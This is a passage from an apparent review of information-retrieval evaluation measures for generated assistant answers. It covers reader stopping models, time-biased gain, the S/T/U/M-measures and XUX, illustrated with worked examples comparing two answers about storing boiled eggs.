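| Foraging, C(rate) varies | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.73 |

The foraging model did best on all three counts, but the comparison wasn't quite even. The researchers tuned the older models to predict which searches would succeed, then tested all the models on where people stopped. They set the foraging model's parameters by hand to represent a casual searcher, which may have suited this task better.

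The probabilities in the table are also hard to reconcile with the published settings. Under those settings, the chance of going past the first element is never more than 39%. To average 0.76, the foraging model would need about 61% of visits to end at the first element. A model in which everyone reads one element should score exactly the share of visits that ended there, but it scored 0.49, which implies only 49%. The size of the foraging model's lead remains uncertain until someone recomputes these figures with the public code.

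The test also provides little evidence about why people stop. Most of the queries were ones people type to reach a particular website, such as "Walmart". The right link is usually near the top and the reader needs only one, so a reader who cares about the goal and a reader who cares about the rate behave almost identically. This may be why the model did nearly as well when only one of its functions could vary.

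Researchers with a large log may not need a theory of the reader, because they can count how many people continue past each item. The continuation probability at item i is the number of people who went past it divided by the number who reached it. *Data-Driven Evaluation Metrics for Heterogeneous Search Engine Result Pages* (Azzopardi, White and colleagues, 2020) calculates this probability separately for each type of element, using 16.4 million page views for 915 popular queries. It reports that the resulting measure predicted gain, time and stopping depth more accurately than the alternatives, including the foraging model.

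How far people read also depended on what they wanted. For queries where at least 90% of clicks went to the same address, people stopped 21.5% earlier than average. For queries where no address received half of the clicks, they went 52.5% further than average. A single value of p would be wrong for both groups, and it would probably be wrong for different kinds of questions to an assistant too.

Both studies took the last click as the stopping point. The 2020 study left out visits without a click because the last item viewed was uncertain. People usually read an assistant's answer without clicking, so counting how often they continue requires some other record of how far they read.

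### How people read model answers

Eye and mouse tracking can provide such a record. It can also test the framework's assumption that people read in order, which often fails at the level of single words. In *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 38 students as they read model-written texts of about 65 words. The students made an average of 109 eye movements per text, 48 of them backward. They were experienced users of English but not native speakers, which may have led to more rereading.

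People also went back over larger parts of an answer. Chang and colleagues compared answers of different lengths and found that people reached the end of short ones quickly, then revisited what they had read. With longer answers, people spent more time on the early part and moved forward more slowly. Individual readers jumped back and forth, and their paths differed greatly.

In the study by de Langis and colleagues, paid raters compared two answers and reread something in 54% of trials. The researchers counted rereading when a rater left the question or one of the answers and later returned, ignoring visits of less than a second. Raters returned to the answer they finally chose in 38.4% of trials and to the rejected one in 25.4%. Much of this was presumably checking before a decision, which someone with a single answer doesn't need to do. But the count leaves out any rereading done within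 an answer without leaving it.

Rereading does not necessarily invalidate a C/W/L model, which requires that readers reach new items in order. It does add time without adding new facts, so a time estimate based on one pass through the text will be too low for later nuggets. Scrolling straight to a table or the last paragraph is a bigger problem, because the reader then sees item 6, for example, without having read item 5.

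The assumption that attention declines holds better. Chang and colleagues and de Langis and colleagues both found a decline, at least on average. But attention can peak after the first words. When Chang and colleagues showed two answers side by side, readers focused on the opening of the right-hand answer, but on the end of the first line and the beginning of the lines below in the left-hand one.

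Attention can also decline without anyone leaving. If people read the first half of an answer slowly and the second half quickly, the eye tracker records less time on the second half even though everyone finished. Using the share of gaze time as W would then make C too low. Records of which words people looked at would give a better estimate of W.

In eye-tracking records, readers skip many words even in the parts they read. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) used a laboratory eye tracker with 24 people, all of whom had at least a master's degree. The answers averaged only 58 words, yet the readers' eyes did not rest on 51% of them. A skipped word is therefore weak evidence that the reader stopped, but a long run of skipped words that continues to the end of the answer is much better evidence.

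Averages also combine people with very different habits. When Chang and colleagues grouped the gaze paths by similarity, one group read at a steady pace to the end and another barely read the answer. Suppose half of the readers finish all eight items of an answer and half leave after the first. The continuation probability is then 0.5 after item 1 and 1.0 after each later item until the end. A constant p that gives the right average depth will still be wrong about both groups.

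Readers who stop early are probably more common in ordinary use than in these studies. Chang and colleagues flagged workers who had spent little time looking at the answers or had viewed few of the characters, then checked those workers' summaries of their conversations and removed 24 of the 83 workers. De Langis and colleagues excluded trials in which a rater read less than 10% of the words. These are sensible ways to remove careless participants, but they also remove the early stopping that a stopping model is supposed to describe.

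It is harder to test with this evidence whether people stop because they have enough. Under INST, people should stop sooner when an answer is better, because they reach their goal sooner. The raters did the opposite. De Langis and colleagues found that they skipped an average of 21.7 words in the rejected answer and 15.6 in the chosen one. In Chang and colleagues' data, people who read further into an answer were more likely to prefer it.

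This pattern fits the idea that readers leave a text when it offers too little for their time. But these people had to judge the answers, so they had a reason to read on after finding a useful fact. Someone who only wants to know whether to throw away an egg has no such reason, so the results don't rule out that people in everyday use stop once they know enough.

Reading time is an even less reliable sign of what people think of a text. Chang and colleagues found that people tended to spend longer on answers they liked, but Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that people spent slightly longer per word on rejected answers (about a fifth of a standard deviation). Their rejected answers were shorter, however, and people may read short texts more thoroughly. The "preferred" and "rejected" labels also came from the original collection of answers, not from the 24 readers' own choices.

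He and colleagues expected people to move faster through better texts, but readers spent more time per unit of screen area on texts with higher ratings. The paper still counts this result as support for its hypothesis. Total fixation time, which excludes the eyes' jumps between words, was instead lower for better texts. On texts and readers held back for testing, predictions based on how predictable the wording was had a correlation of 0.31 with human ratings. Adding the eye movements raised it to 0.34, so they provided only a little extra information about quality.

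### When leaving is a good sign

Someone who closes a chat after ten seconds may have found the answer or given up on it. The same ambiguity arises when someone leaves a search results page without clicking. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, argued that leaving without clicking, which search companies used to treat as a failure, is often a success because the results page can contain the answer. They called this "good abandonment".

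Li and colleagues sampled 3,600 queries from Google's logs for the United States, Japan and China, all from users who then neither clicked on anything nor searched again for 24 hours. The researchers first judged from the query alone whether an ideal results page could have met the user's need. The share of queries for which they answered yes or maybe ranged from 19.0% on desktop in Japan to 54.8% on mobile in the United States.

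These numbers are upper limits, because the real page may not have contained the answer. When the researchers checked the pages, they judged that the need had clearly or possibly been met in 56% of the promising desktop cases and 70% of the mobile ones. In the log, two users each searched once and left. One had typed "1 USD in GBP", and the page showed the exchange rate. The other had asked about the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport, and the page did not give it.

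Even this check relied on the researchers' opinion of the pages. Nobody had asked the users, so someone who saw the exchange rate might still have wanted something else. In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, Williams and colleagues (2016) note that good abandonment is a problem for most measures of satisfaction, which usually depend on clicks and time spent on pages. They add that the problem is worse on phones, where search companies try to satisfy people directly on the results page.

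An assistant shows the user the whole answer, so a successful visit will often look like an abandoned one. The absence of a second question doesn't show which it was. To tune the older models in the Bing test, Azzopardi and colleagues counted a search as successful if the user did not rephrase it, so a user who gave up completely also counted as a success.

Fitting a better stopping model to the same logs still won't distinguish readers who left satisfied from those who left because the text was too slow. The foraging model multiplies two probabilities of continuing, one based on the reader's goal and the other on the rate. If these are 50% and 90%, the overall chance of continuing is 45%, and readers who stop are usually satisfied. Swapping the two numbers also gives 45%, but now readers who stop usually do so because the text is too slow. In both cases, the logs show only that 55% of readers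 stopped.

The position of the nuggets helps show whether a stop was a success or a failure. Suppose two people read the egg answers at four words a second and stop after seven seconds, or 28 words. The one with Answer A has seen the one-week figure, which is at word 20. The one with Answer B has read only about boiling eggs. The second person's stop is probably a failure, unless they already knew the answer or had to leave for another reason.

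A reader who stops soon after a nugget is more likely to have succeeded, but stopping there can still be a mistake. A reader who leaves Answer A after seven seconds has not reached the two-hour exception, and may eat an egg left on the counter overnight. A confident false answer can also make readers stop in the same place as a correct one.

A developer could directly ask a random sample of users, as they leave, whether they got what they needed. Combining their replies with how far each person had read would give an estimate of the share of satisfied readers among those who stop at each point. Feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down comes from only 1% to 3% of users, according to an estimate cited by Chang and colleagues, and those users may not be typical.

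## How gain, time and stopping become one score

Researchers combine gain, time and stopping into one score in three main ways. They can discount each piece of gain by the time it takes to reach, divide the gain by the time, or subtract a penalty for every second.

The table shows the results for the two egg answers, counting only reading time at four words a second. The discount assumes that half of the remaining readers leave every 30 seconds, and the time penalty is 0.01 units of gain per second.

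| Method | Formula | Unit | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | sum of gain × share of readers still there | gain per reader | 1.34 | 0.57 |
| Divide | total gain / total seconds | gain per second | 0.107 | 0.020 |
| Subtract | total gain − price × total seconds | gain | 1.45 | 1.00 |

Answer A wins by every method here. But B would win under discounting if readers were patient enough, and under subtraction if the penalty per second were small enough.

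### Discounting gain by elapsed time

Smucker and Clarke (2012), in *Time-based Calibration Of Effectiveness Measures*, introduced the best-known measure of this type, time-biased gain. For an answer made up of nuggets, it is:

> score = g₁ × D(T(1)) + g₂ × D(T(2)) + g₃ × D(T(3)) + …

Here gₖ is the gain from the kth nugget, T(k) is the time it takes to reach it, and D(t) is the share of readers still reading at time t. A more general version replaces the sum with the integral ∫ D(t) dG(t), where G(t) is the total gain up to time t. The integral also works when gain builds up gradually, as it might in a video.

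Smucker and Clarke used an exponential curve for D:

> D(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The half-life, h, is the time after which half of the readers have stopped. With a half-life of 30 seconds, the scores of the egg answers are:

> A: 1.0 × 0.891 + 0.6 × 0.749 = 1.34
>
> B: 1.0 × 0.420 + 0.6 × 0.177 + 0.4 × 0.111 = 0.57

These numbers are averages over many readers. No single reader gets a gain of 0.57 from Answer B, because each one has either reached a nugget or not:

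| Gain | Readers of Answer A | Readers of Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 14% | 24% |
| 1.6 | 75% | 7% |
| 2.0 | | 11% |

The exponential curve makes the strong assumption that the reader's chance of leaving in the next second is always the same, regardless of what they have found so far. When all the items in a text take equally long to read, this is the same as the constant-patience model. For example, a continuation probability of 0.8 after every 50 words corresponds to a half-life of about 39 seconds.

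An equal delay before each answer can't change which one scores higher. A ten-second wait, for example, lowers both egg answers' scores by 21%, to 1.06 and 0.45. Text after the last nugget has no effect on the score, so Answer A would still score 1.34 if it ended with 400 words of pleasantries.

Smucker and Clarke calibrated the measure with a user study and validated it on a collection of documents and questions from TREC, a long-running series of search experiments. This supports using the measure for people searching documents, but it doesn't show how long people stay with a chat answer.

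The original half-life was 224 seconds, which Smucker and Clarke based on the log of a commercial search engine, according to *Evaluating Contextual Suggestion* (Dean-Hall, Clarke and colleagues, 2013). Dean-Hall and colleagues kept this half-life when they adapted the measure to a TREC task in which systems suggest places to visit in an unfamiliar city. Each suggestion had a short description and a link to a web page.

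They estimated from timing logs that people took 7.45 seconds to judge a description and 8.49 seconds to judge a page. They left out the slowest 10% of judgments, partly because some people had taken a break. They assumed travelers would open a page only if they liked its description. A traveler who likes the first two descriptions therefore reaches the third suggestion after 31.9 seconds, and one who dislikes both reaches it after 14.9 seconds.

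With a half-life of 224 seconds, the third suggestion keeps 91% of its value for the first traveler and 95% for the second. Even the fifth suggestion, the last in the test, keeps at least 82%. Elapsed time therefore had little effect on the scores. A separate rule that halved the value of everything after each suggestion the traveler disliked had more effect. Dean-Hall and colleagues describe that halving factor as completely arbitrary.

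They then ranked 27 systems by this score and by precision over the first five suggestions. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.85, and one system fell six places. The comparison shows how much the choice of measure affects the ranking, but not which ranking travelers would agree with.

### How the half-life can decide the winner

Since most of Answer B's nuggets come late, its score depends heavily on the half-life:

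| Half-life | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 1.13 | 0.20 |
| 30 s | 1.34 | 0.57 |
| 60 s | 1.46 | 1.03 |
| 120 s | 1.53 | 1.43 |
| 160 s | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 224 s | 1.56 | 1.66 |

The order reverses at a half-life of about 160 seconds. When readers are more patient than that, enough of them reach B's freezing advice to make up for the delay in its other nuggets.

Published half-lives fall on both sides of that point. Jiang and Allan tried many settings of time-biased gain on their 80 search sessions, and the scores best matched the searchers' ratings with a half-life of 31 seconds. With that half-life, Answer A scores higher than Answer B, 1.35 to 0.59, but with the original 224 seconds, Answer B scores higher, 1.66 to 1.56.

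The two values don't necessarily contradict each other. One describes how long people in a search log kept going, while the other makes scores agree with ratings from a different set of sessions. Both come from people looking through several documents, so neither is a good default for a single answer about eggs. Until someone measures a half-life for the kind of question being tested, a benchmark could report scores for a range of half-lives and the half-life at which the ranking changes.

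### Counting characters instead of seconds

The S-measure discounts gain by the amount of text that comes before it. Sakai and Kato, in *One Click One Revisited*, examined it on a Japanese task similar to an assistant's job. Systems received a short query and had to return one concise text that would satisfy the user immediately, with the most important facts first. Human assessors marked where each nugget appeared in the text.

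> S = sum of w × max(0, L − offset) over the nuggets in the text / the same sum for an ideal text

Here w is a nugget's weight, the offset is its position in characters, and L is the reader's patience, also in characters. A nugget's value falls by the same amount for each character before it, reaching zero at L. This is equivalent to the same number of readers leaving at each character until none are left.

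The ideal text contains only the shortest string that conveys each nugget, in order of importance. For the cartoonist Osamu Tezuka, the string for the date of birth is "1928.11.03". Dividing an answer's score by the ideal text's score puts easy and difficult questions on a similar scale, but it can't change which of two answers to the same question ranks higher.

The official patience was 500 Japanese characters, or about one minute of reading. Sakai and Kato recalculated the ranking of the ten systems with other values. Allowing two minutes hardly changed the ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Allowing only 30 seconds lowered the correlation to 0.78 or 0.73, depending on how they combined the judgments of two assessors, and reversed two notable pairs of systems. In each pair, one system covered more of the important facts and the other put the most important facts nearer the beginning.

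For a query about a Japanese resort, one system's text contained four of the nuggets and scored 0.200 with one minute of patience, while another's contained three and scored 0.332. With 30 seconds of patience, the first text scored 0.120 and the second 0.528.

A reader with one minute can read 240 words. With L set to 240, the linear discount gives the egg answers scores of 1.39 for Answer A and 0.38 for Answer B, before division by the ideal text's score. Answer B overtakes Answer A when L reaches 1,080 words, or four and a half minutes. At that setting, half of the readers would leave within 135 seconds, which is not far from the 160-second half-life of the exponential version.

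Like time-biased gain, the S-measure is not affected by text after the last nugget. Sakai and Kato therefore added the T-measure, which divides the combined length of the nuggets' essential strings by the length of the whole text. For a query about the three duties of a Japanese citizen, two systems gave all three and had S scores of 0.977 and 0.988. Their T scores were 0.014 and 0.400, because the first system's text was mostly padding.

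Sakai and Kato combined the two measures into one score, with a setting, β, for how much more S should count than T:

> combined score = (1 + β²) × T × S / (β² × T + S)

If β is 10, the two texts score 0.58 and 0.97, so even a small weight on brevity separates them clearly. But T counts every character outside the essential strings as waste, including the words that make a sentence readable, so a high weight on T would favor answers that leave those words out.

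The U-measure extends the same idea from a single text to everything a person reads during a search. It places all the text in the order in which the person read it, and Sakai, in *How Intuitive Are Diversified Search Metrics?*, calls the result a trailtext. Each useful item then loses value according to its position in the trailtext:

> U = sum of g × max(0, 1 − position / L)

This lets us score readers who jump around. Suppose someone scrolls straight to word 361 of Answer B and reads from there. The freezing advice ends at word 380 of the answer, which is word 20 of that person's trailtext. If reading speed is constant, discounting by position in the trailtext is basically the same as discounting by time.

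Without eye or mouse tracking, researchers have to construct the trailtext from assumptions. Sakai assumed that searchers read every 200-character summary in a list of results and exactly 20% of each relevant page.

In that study L was 132,000 characters, based on statistics from 21.8 million Bing sessions. That is roughly 22,000 English words, or an hour and a half of reading. At that value, Answer B would beat Answer A by 1.98 to 1.60, because an L that suits a long search session barely penalizes a slow answer to one question.

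### Dividing gain by time

Dividing gain by reading time gives the reader's gain per second. Answer A gives a gain of 1.6 in 15 seconds, or 0.107 per second, and Answer B gives 2.0 in 100 seconds, or 0.020 per second. No patience setting is necessary if everyone reads to the end.

If readers stop at different points, there are two ways to calculate their average gain per second. Suppose half of A's readers leave after five seconds with a gain of 1.0, and half finish after fifteen seconds with a gain of 1.6. Dividing their average gain of 1.3 by their average time of ten seconds gives 0.13 per second. Averaging the readers' individual rates gives 0.153, which is higher because the people who left early had a rate of 0.2 and count as much as those who stayed three times as long.

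Jiang and Allan showed that many older search measures are ratios of one kind or the other, with the same effort for every result. In the version of rank-biased precision they tested, for example, pⁱ⁻¹ is the chance of reaching result i, gᵢ is its gain and eᵢ is the effort of examining it:

> score = sum of pⁱ⁻¹ × gᵢ / sum of pⁱ⁻¹ × eᵢ

The older measure has eᵢ = 1 throughout. Jiang and Allan's adaptive-effort measures use a different eᵢ for relevant and non-relevant results. In one version, examining a non-relevant result takes a quarter of the effort of a relevant one. In another, the effort is proportional to the average times from their search records. The table shows the correlation between some of the resulting scores and the searchers' ratings:

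| Measure | Equal effort | Quarter effort for non-relevant results | Effort from recorded times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.326 | 0.295 | 0.228 |
| Rank-biased precision with degrees of relevance, p = 0.6 | 0.402 | 0.463 | 0.444 |
| Readers stop after a sufficiently relevant result | 0.385 | 0.427 | 0.375 |

The best of these, at 0.463, also did slightly better than time-biased gain (0.440) and the U-measure (0.445), even though Jiang and Allan had tuned both of those to fit the same ratings. The differences are small for 80 sessions, since a correlation of 0.463 in a sample of that size is compatible with a true value from about 0.27 to 0.62. Jiang and Allan found that the adaptive measure predicted ratings significantly better than time-biased gain, but they tested this on 100 overlapping samples of the same sessions, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

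Surprisingly, a rough guess about effort did better than recorded times. Jiang and Allan suggest that time is only one part of effort and leaves out the burden of thinking and making decisions. A narrower explanation also fits the numbers. If a highly relevant result takes one unit of effort, a non-relevant result takes 0.26 units according to the recorded times and 0.25 according to the guess. The two versions differ substantially only for results in the middle grade, which take 0.61 units according to the recorded times and 1 unit according to the guess. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether time is a poor measure of effort in general.

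A ratio falls when useless text follows the last nugget. If Answer A ended with 400 words of pleasantries, its gain per second would drop from 0.107 to 0.014, which is below Answer B's 0.020. This penalty makes a ratio better than a discount if people read the extra words, but not if they can see at a glance that the useful part is over.

The result also depends on which seconds are in the total. Adding 11 seconds for typing and waiting lowers A's rate to 0.062 and B's to 0.018, which reduces A's rate from more than five times B's to about three and a half times.

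Dividing by time makes the most sense when readers can use the time they save to gain something equally valuable elsewhere. A researcher going through hundreds of documents may be able to do this, but someone with one question about eggs cannot, because Answer A provides no further gain after 15 seconds. Leaving out a fact can raise the rate, but for that person a high rate may not make up for the missing fact.

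### Subtracting a price for each second

The third method puts gain and time on the same scale:

> score = total gain − c × total seconds

The parameter c is the gain a reader would give up to save one second. Sakai and Kato mention an earlier model by Yang and Lad that also defines usefulness as the benefit minus the effort of reading.

Answer A scores 1.6 − 15c and Answer B scores 2.0 − 100c, so they are equal when c is about 0.0047. At that value of c, the one-week figure alone is worth about three and a half minutes of reading. A reader should prefer Answer B only if they would spend longer than that to get the figure.

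Unlike the other methods, subtraction can give a negative score, which is sensible for an answer that takes more time than it is worth. With a time weight of 0.02, Answer B scores exactly zero, and with any higher weight the user would have done better not to read it.

The difficulty is deciding how much gain should offset each second of reading. A rubric may give the freezing advice a weight of 0.4 without specifying how many seconds that is worth. Researchers could ask people whether they would read for another 85 seconds to learn how well boiled eggs freeze, but the answers would probably differ between someone cooking dinner and someone with an hour to spare. Deducting the same amount for every second also treats the hundredth second like the first, which is wrong for anyone who has to leave in a minute.

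### Keeping gain and time apart

A benchmark can report gain and time separately instead of choosing an exchange rate between them. *cwl_eval* (Azzopardi, Thomas and Moffat, 2019) presents a program that does this for search results within the C/W/L framework. From one model of the reader, the program calculates the expected gain and expected cost, each per item and in total, and the expected number of items the reader examines. According to PyPI's *C/W/L Evaluation Script*, it can also report how much the unjudged items could change each figure.

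With the exponential stopping model, the expected total gain is the same as time-biased gain. The expected total time is the area under the curve D(t) up to the end of the answer:

| Half-life | A: gain | A: time | B: gain | B: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 1.34 | 12.7 s | 0.57 | 39.0 s |
| 160 s | 1.55 | 14.5 s | 1.55 | 81.2 s |
| 224 s | 1.56 | 14.7 s | 1.66 | 86.0 s |

At a half-life of 30 seconds, A's readers gain more on average and spend less time, so comparing the answers requires no exchange rate between gain and time. At 160 seconds, the answers have equal gain, but B's readers spend more than five times as long. Time-biased gain still gives the two answers the same score, because time lowers that score only by making readers leave.

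At 224 seconds, B's readers gain an extra 0.10 and spend an extra 71 seconds. Most people who saw those two figures would probably not call B the better answer, even though its time-biased gain is higher.

In search, the choice between total gain and rate of gain often makes no difference. *A Meta-Evaluation of C/W/L/A Metrics* (Chen and Sakai, 2023) compared seven ways of turning the gain from individual items into a score. With models such as rank-biased precision, where stopping doesn't depend on what the reader finds, the expected number of items is the same for every system. The rate per item is therefore the total divided by a constant, and the two always put systems in the same order. When the rate is per second and one answer is seven times as long as the other, the divisor is no longer constant, so the two orders can differ.

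Chen and Sakai also tested how stable the measures were, using results from 77 runs of search systems on two collections. The expected rate of gain was especially good at ranking the systems consistently across different sets of questions and at finding statistically significant differences between the systems. They point out that a measure can be stable without capturing what users care about.

### A spread of scores for different readers

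A single half-life leaves out differences between readers, but Clarke describes simulations of time-biased gain that include them. The simplest way is to draw a different half-life for each of many simulated readers and calculate each reader's score with it.

Suppose readers fall into five equally large groups, with half-lives of 15, 30, 60, 120 and 224 seconds. Based on the earlier table, the groups' scores for Answer A range from 1.13 to 1.56 and average 1.41. Their scores for Answer B range from 0.20 to 1.66 and average 0.98. Answer A scores higher for every group except the most patient one.

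Answer A serves all five groups fairly well, while Answer B is excellent for some and almost worthless for others. A developer who wants to avoid very bad experiences could compare the scores of the least patient groups instead of the averages.

Scoring Answer B for a single average reader would give too high a result. The mean half-life of the five groups is about 90 seconds, and a reader with that half-life would get 1.28 from the answer. The true average is 0.98, because the very impatient readers lose more than the very patient ones gain.

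Even readers with the same half-life stop at different times, so individual readers' gains vary more than the group averages do. Readers also want different things. Someone who only wants to know whether boiled eggs freeze well would get nothing from Answer A, however patient they are.

### A test with mobile summaries

The M-measure includes this last kind of variation. Kato, Pavlu and colleagues designed it in *Two-layered Summaries for Mobile Search* (2016) for summaries that open with a short section containing facts for everyone and links to further facts. A summary about a film director, for example, might have links for "career" and "family". Each reader follows the link that interests them, reads the text behind it, then returns to the opening.

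> M = sum of P(i) × Uᵢ

P(i) is the share of people interested in topic i, and Uᵢ is the U-measure for the text those people would read. Kato and colleagues estimated the shares by asking ten online workers per query which topics interested them.

Kato and colleagues then tested whether people preferred the summaries with higher scores. They took summaries from seven systems for 25 common queries in English and 25 in Japanese, and showed workers every pair. The workers had already spent at least three minutes searching for information on the subject. The researchers told the workers to consider both how much useful information they could get from each summary and how quickly.

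With the best patience setting for each language, most workers preferred the summary with the higher M-measure in 74.2% of English pairs and 70.6% of Japanese pairs. This is a fairly good result for a formula, though Kato and colleagues used the same pairs to choose the best of five settings for each language.

The best settings make it hard to credit the result to the time discount. The default patience was 1,500 characters in English and 500 in Japanese, or about one minute of reading. Agreement was highest at 16 times the default in English (about 16 minutes) and four times the default in Japanese (about four minutes). The workers spent an average of only 26.1 seconds on an English comparison and 22.5 seconds on a Japanese one. A fact reached after 26 seconds keeps 97% of its value if patience runs out after 16 minutes.

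Workers were therefore choosing between summaries in half a minute and had been told to consider speed, yet the formula matched their choices best when it gave speed almost no weight. Kato and colleagues suggest that the workers may have been more patient than ordinary searchers. Alternatively, workers may have mostly checked which facts each summary contained, scanning for them in any order, which would make the order matter less than the formula assumes.

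The measure worked almost as well with only the text behind the links as with the whole summary, but much worse with only the opening. The content behind the links may have driven people's choices, or systems that did well there may have done well everywhere. Assuming that all topics were equally popular lowered agreement slightly.

The summaries also contained only links and facts from a list the organizers supplied. None of them opened with a long passage of padding, so the test can't show whether a stronger time discount would match people's preferences when some texts are full of it.

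## Applying these measures to generated answers and conversations

Researchers designed most of these measures for lists of search results. Each result is a separate item, so judges can assess it once and reuse that judgment for every search engine that returns it. An assistant writes one continuous text, which often differs each time someone asks the same question. To score these answers the same way, an evaluator has to divide each one into items and judge them anew.

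### Dividing an answer into pieces

In *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval*, Gienapp, Scells and colleagues (2024) call the pieces of a generated answer "statements". A statement can be a phrase, a sentence or a whole paragraph, as long as a judge can assess it with little or no surrounding text. Dividing answers by hand takes a lot of work and is hard to repeat consistently. A program can instead split the text after every sentence or cited source, or the model can mark the statements as it writes.

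The size of the pieces changes the score if the discount depends on a piece's position. Gienapp and colleagues consider nDCG, a standard search measure, a suitable starting point for generated answers. Its usual discount divides the gain of the item at position i by log₂(i + 1), so the third item keeps half of its value and the seventh keeps a third. They add that nobody yet knows whether this discount fits people reading generated text. Applied to the two egg answers, it gives these totals:

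| Length of each piece | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 1.30 | 0.56 |
| 50 words | 1.60 | 0.84 |
| 100 words | 1.60 | 1.10 |

Answer B's score doubles when the pieces grow from 20 words to 100, although the text is the same. Discounts based on seconds or characters avoid this problem because a fact's distance from the start doesn't depend on how the evaluator divides the text.

The assistant also chooses the order of the pieces. A search engine can only rearrange existing documents, but a language model can put any fact anywhere in its answer. A declining discount favors answers that begin with the most important information, as news articles do. This suits the egg question but suits a recipe less well, because the last step is as necessary as the first and can't come any earlier.

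Some assistants search the web before they answer, and a program reads the list of results. Alaofi and colleagues point out that this program can read much further down the list than a person would, so a discount meant for human readers may be wrong for that step.

### A reading model for generated answers

Gienapp and colleagues knew of no studies of how people read generated answers, so they took three assumptions from research on how people read documents. People read statements in order, pay less attention as they go on, and stop when they have read enough. The resulting measure is a discounted sum of gain within the C/W/L framework.

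Gienapp and colleagues left out three other findings from the same research. Readers may pay more attention just after a relevant passage, they look most closely at words from their own query, and they skip irrelevant parts. Gienapp and colleagues ignored skipping because an irrelevant statement adds no gain whether or not anyone reads it. But skipping also lets readers reach later statements sooner. If a reader skips the first 100 words of Answer B, they reach the one-week figure after 12.5 seconds instead of 37.5. With a half-life of 30 seconds, the figure's value rises from 0.42 to 0.75.

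The discount is also hard to combine with the assumption that people stop when they have read enough. Gienapp and colleagues give each position a weight that is the same for every answer, but people who stop once they are satisfied will stop earlier when the key fact comes earlier. Representing this behavior requires a model such as INST, in which the chance of continuing depends on the gain so far.

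### Whether reading effort is too small to matter

Gienapp and colleagues also considered penalizing effort, but decided against it. People often give up on a list of results because opening and reading more pages is too much work. With a generated answer, the system has already chosen and combined the sources, so the user only has to read a text that is often short. The researchers argue that people therefore stop because they are satisfied or because the answer seems inadequate, and that the remaining effort is too small to distinguish systems reliably.

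A comparison between two assistants depends on the difference in reading time between their answers, which can be large even if both are quicker than searching. Reading an answer does take less effort than reading its sources, since ten web pages of 1,000 words each would take about 42 minutes at the average reading speed.

The argument holds for very short answers. The answers in one of the eye-tracking studies averaged 58 words, or 15 seconds of reading, so an answer twice as long would take only another 15 seconds. In the training run described earlier, however, answers grew from about a minute and a half of reading to four minutes. The reports from the research agents that Wang and colleagues tested are even longer. A 10,000-character report takes about seven minutes to read if it is in English, and the 12,000-character report that scored lower would take almost a minute and a half more.

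The gap can be wider over a whole conversation. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model in two ways and had both versions solve mathematics problems with a simulated user. One version showed the user an average of 2,255 tokens per conversation and solved 74.1% of the problems, while the other showed 541 tokens and solved 79.6%. A token is a word or part of a word, and four tokens make roughly three English words, so the difference is about 1,300 words, or more than five minutes of reading.

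Conversations with real users vary even more. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) measured the effort a conversation took as the number of tokens the user wrote plus half the number the assistant wrote. Among travel-planning sessions with top-quality results, this total ranged from 854 to 60,324. Some of this 70-fold range probably comes from differences between users and their trips, so it doesn't show that one assistant consistently takes more effort than another.

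Reading times recorded from users may vary too much to distinguish similar answers, but a benchmark avoids this problem if it estimates reading time from word count.

### Scoring a summary line by line

In *Plans for Evaluating Structured Generative Search Summaries*, Sakai, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a measure for the summaries that search engines now show above their results. These summaries usually begin with a short overview, followed by sections with headings and a list of cited documents. The measure takes the cited documents as given and scores only the summary.

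The overview, each heading and each statement count as one line. Sakai and colleagues assume that people read from the top and, for simplicity, that they are equally likely to stop after any line (a uniform abandonment distribution).

They also set a maximum number of lines that anyone will read. This limit can be based on search logs or on an assumed reading speed, such as 500 characters a minute for Korean. If readers allow two minutes and a line averages 50 characters, the limit is 20 lines.

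Each line then gets points based on labels of "perfectly", "partially" or "no" from people or language models. For the overview, they judge how well it meets the user's need, how well the cited documents support it, and how well it represents the sections below. They judge a heading by how well the statements under it match it, and a statement by its relevance to the query and its support in the cited documents. Each criterion has its own weight.

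The expected user experience, or XUX, combines the points with the stopping model:

> X(l) = points for lines 1 to l / l
>
> XUX = (X(1) + X(2) + … + X(L)) / L

X(l) is the experience of someone who stops after line l, and L is the number of lines in the summary or the maximum, whichever is smaller. The table shows XUX for two orderings of a five-line summary about boiled eggs. To keep the example simple, the overview gets points only for meeting the user's need and the statements only for relevance, all with a weight of 1.

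| Line | Exception first | Points | X | Boiling first | Points | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview: one week in the fridge | 1 | 1.00 | Overview: one week in the fridge | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Heading: eggs left out | 1 | 1.00 | Heading: how to boil eggs | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Two-hour exception | 1 | 1.00 | Boiling instructions | 0 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Heading: how to boil eggs | 1 | 1.00 | Heading: eggs left out | 1 | 0.75 |
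| 5 | Boiling instructions | 0 | 0.80 | Two-hour exception | 1 | 0.80 |
| XUX | | | 0.96 | | | 0.84 |

The first ordering scores higher because only readers who reach the last line see the useless statement. The heading about boiling earns a full point in both versions because it is accurate, even though nobody needed the statement it describes.

X is a rate of gain per line, and XUX averages the rates of readers who stop at different points. XUX therefore penalizes bad lines but gives no extra credit for additional good ones. A summary with only the overview would score 1.00, the same as one that also gave the two-hour exception.

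Under the uniform distribution, readers are also more patient with longer texts. In a summary of five lines, a fifth of the readers stop after the overview and the average reader gets through three lines. In a summary of 20 lines, a twentieth stop after the overview and the average rises to 10.5 lines. With a half-life in seconds, by contrast, adding text at the end doesn't change how many readers stop near the beginning.

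Sakai and colleagues intend the maximum length to penalize very long summaries, but lines beyond the limit have no effect on XUX. With a limit of three lines, the first ordering would score 1.00 instead of 0.96, because its useless last line would no longer count. Because XUX measures length in lines, a three-word heading counts as much as a 40-word statement, and reading speed affects the score only through the limit.

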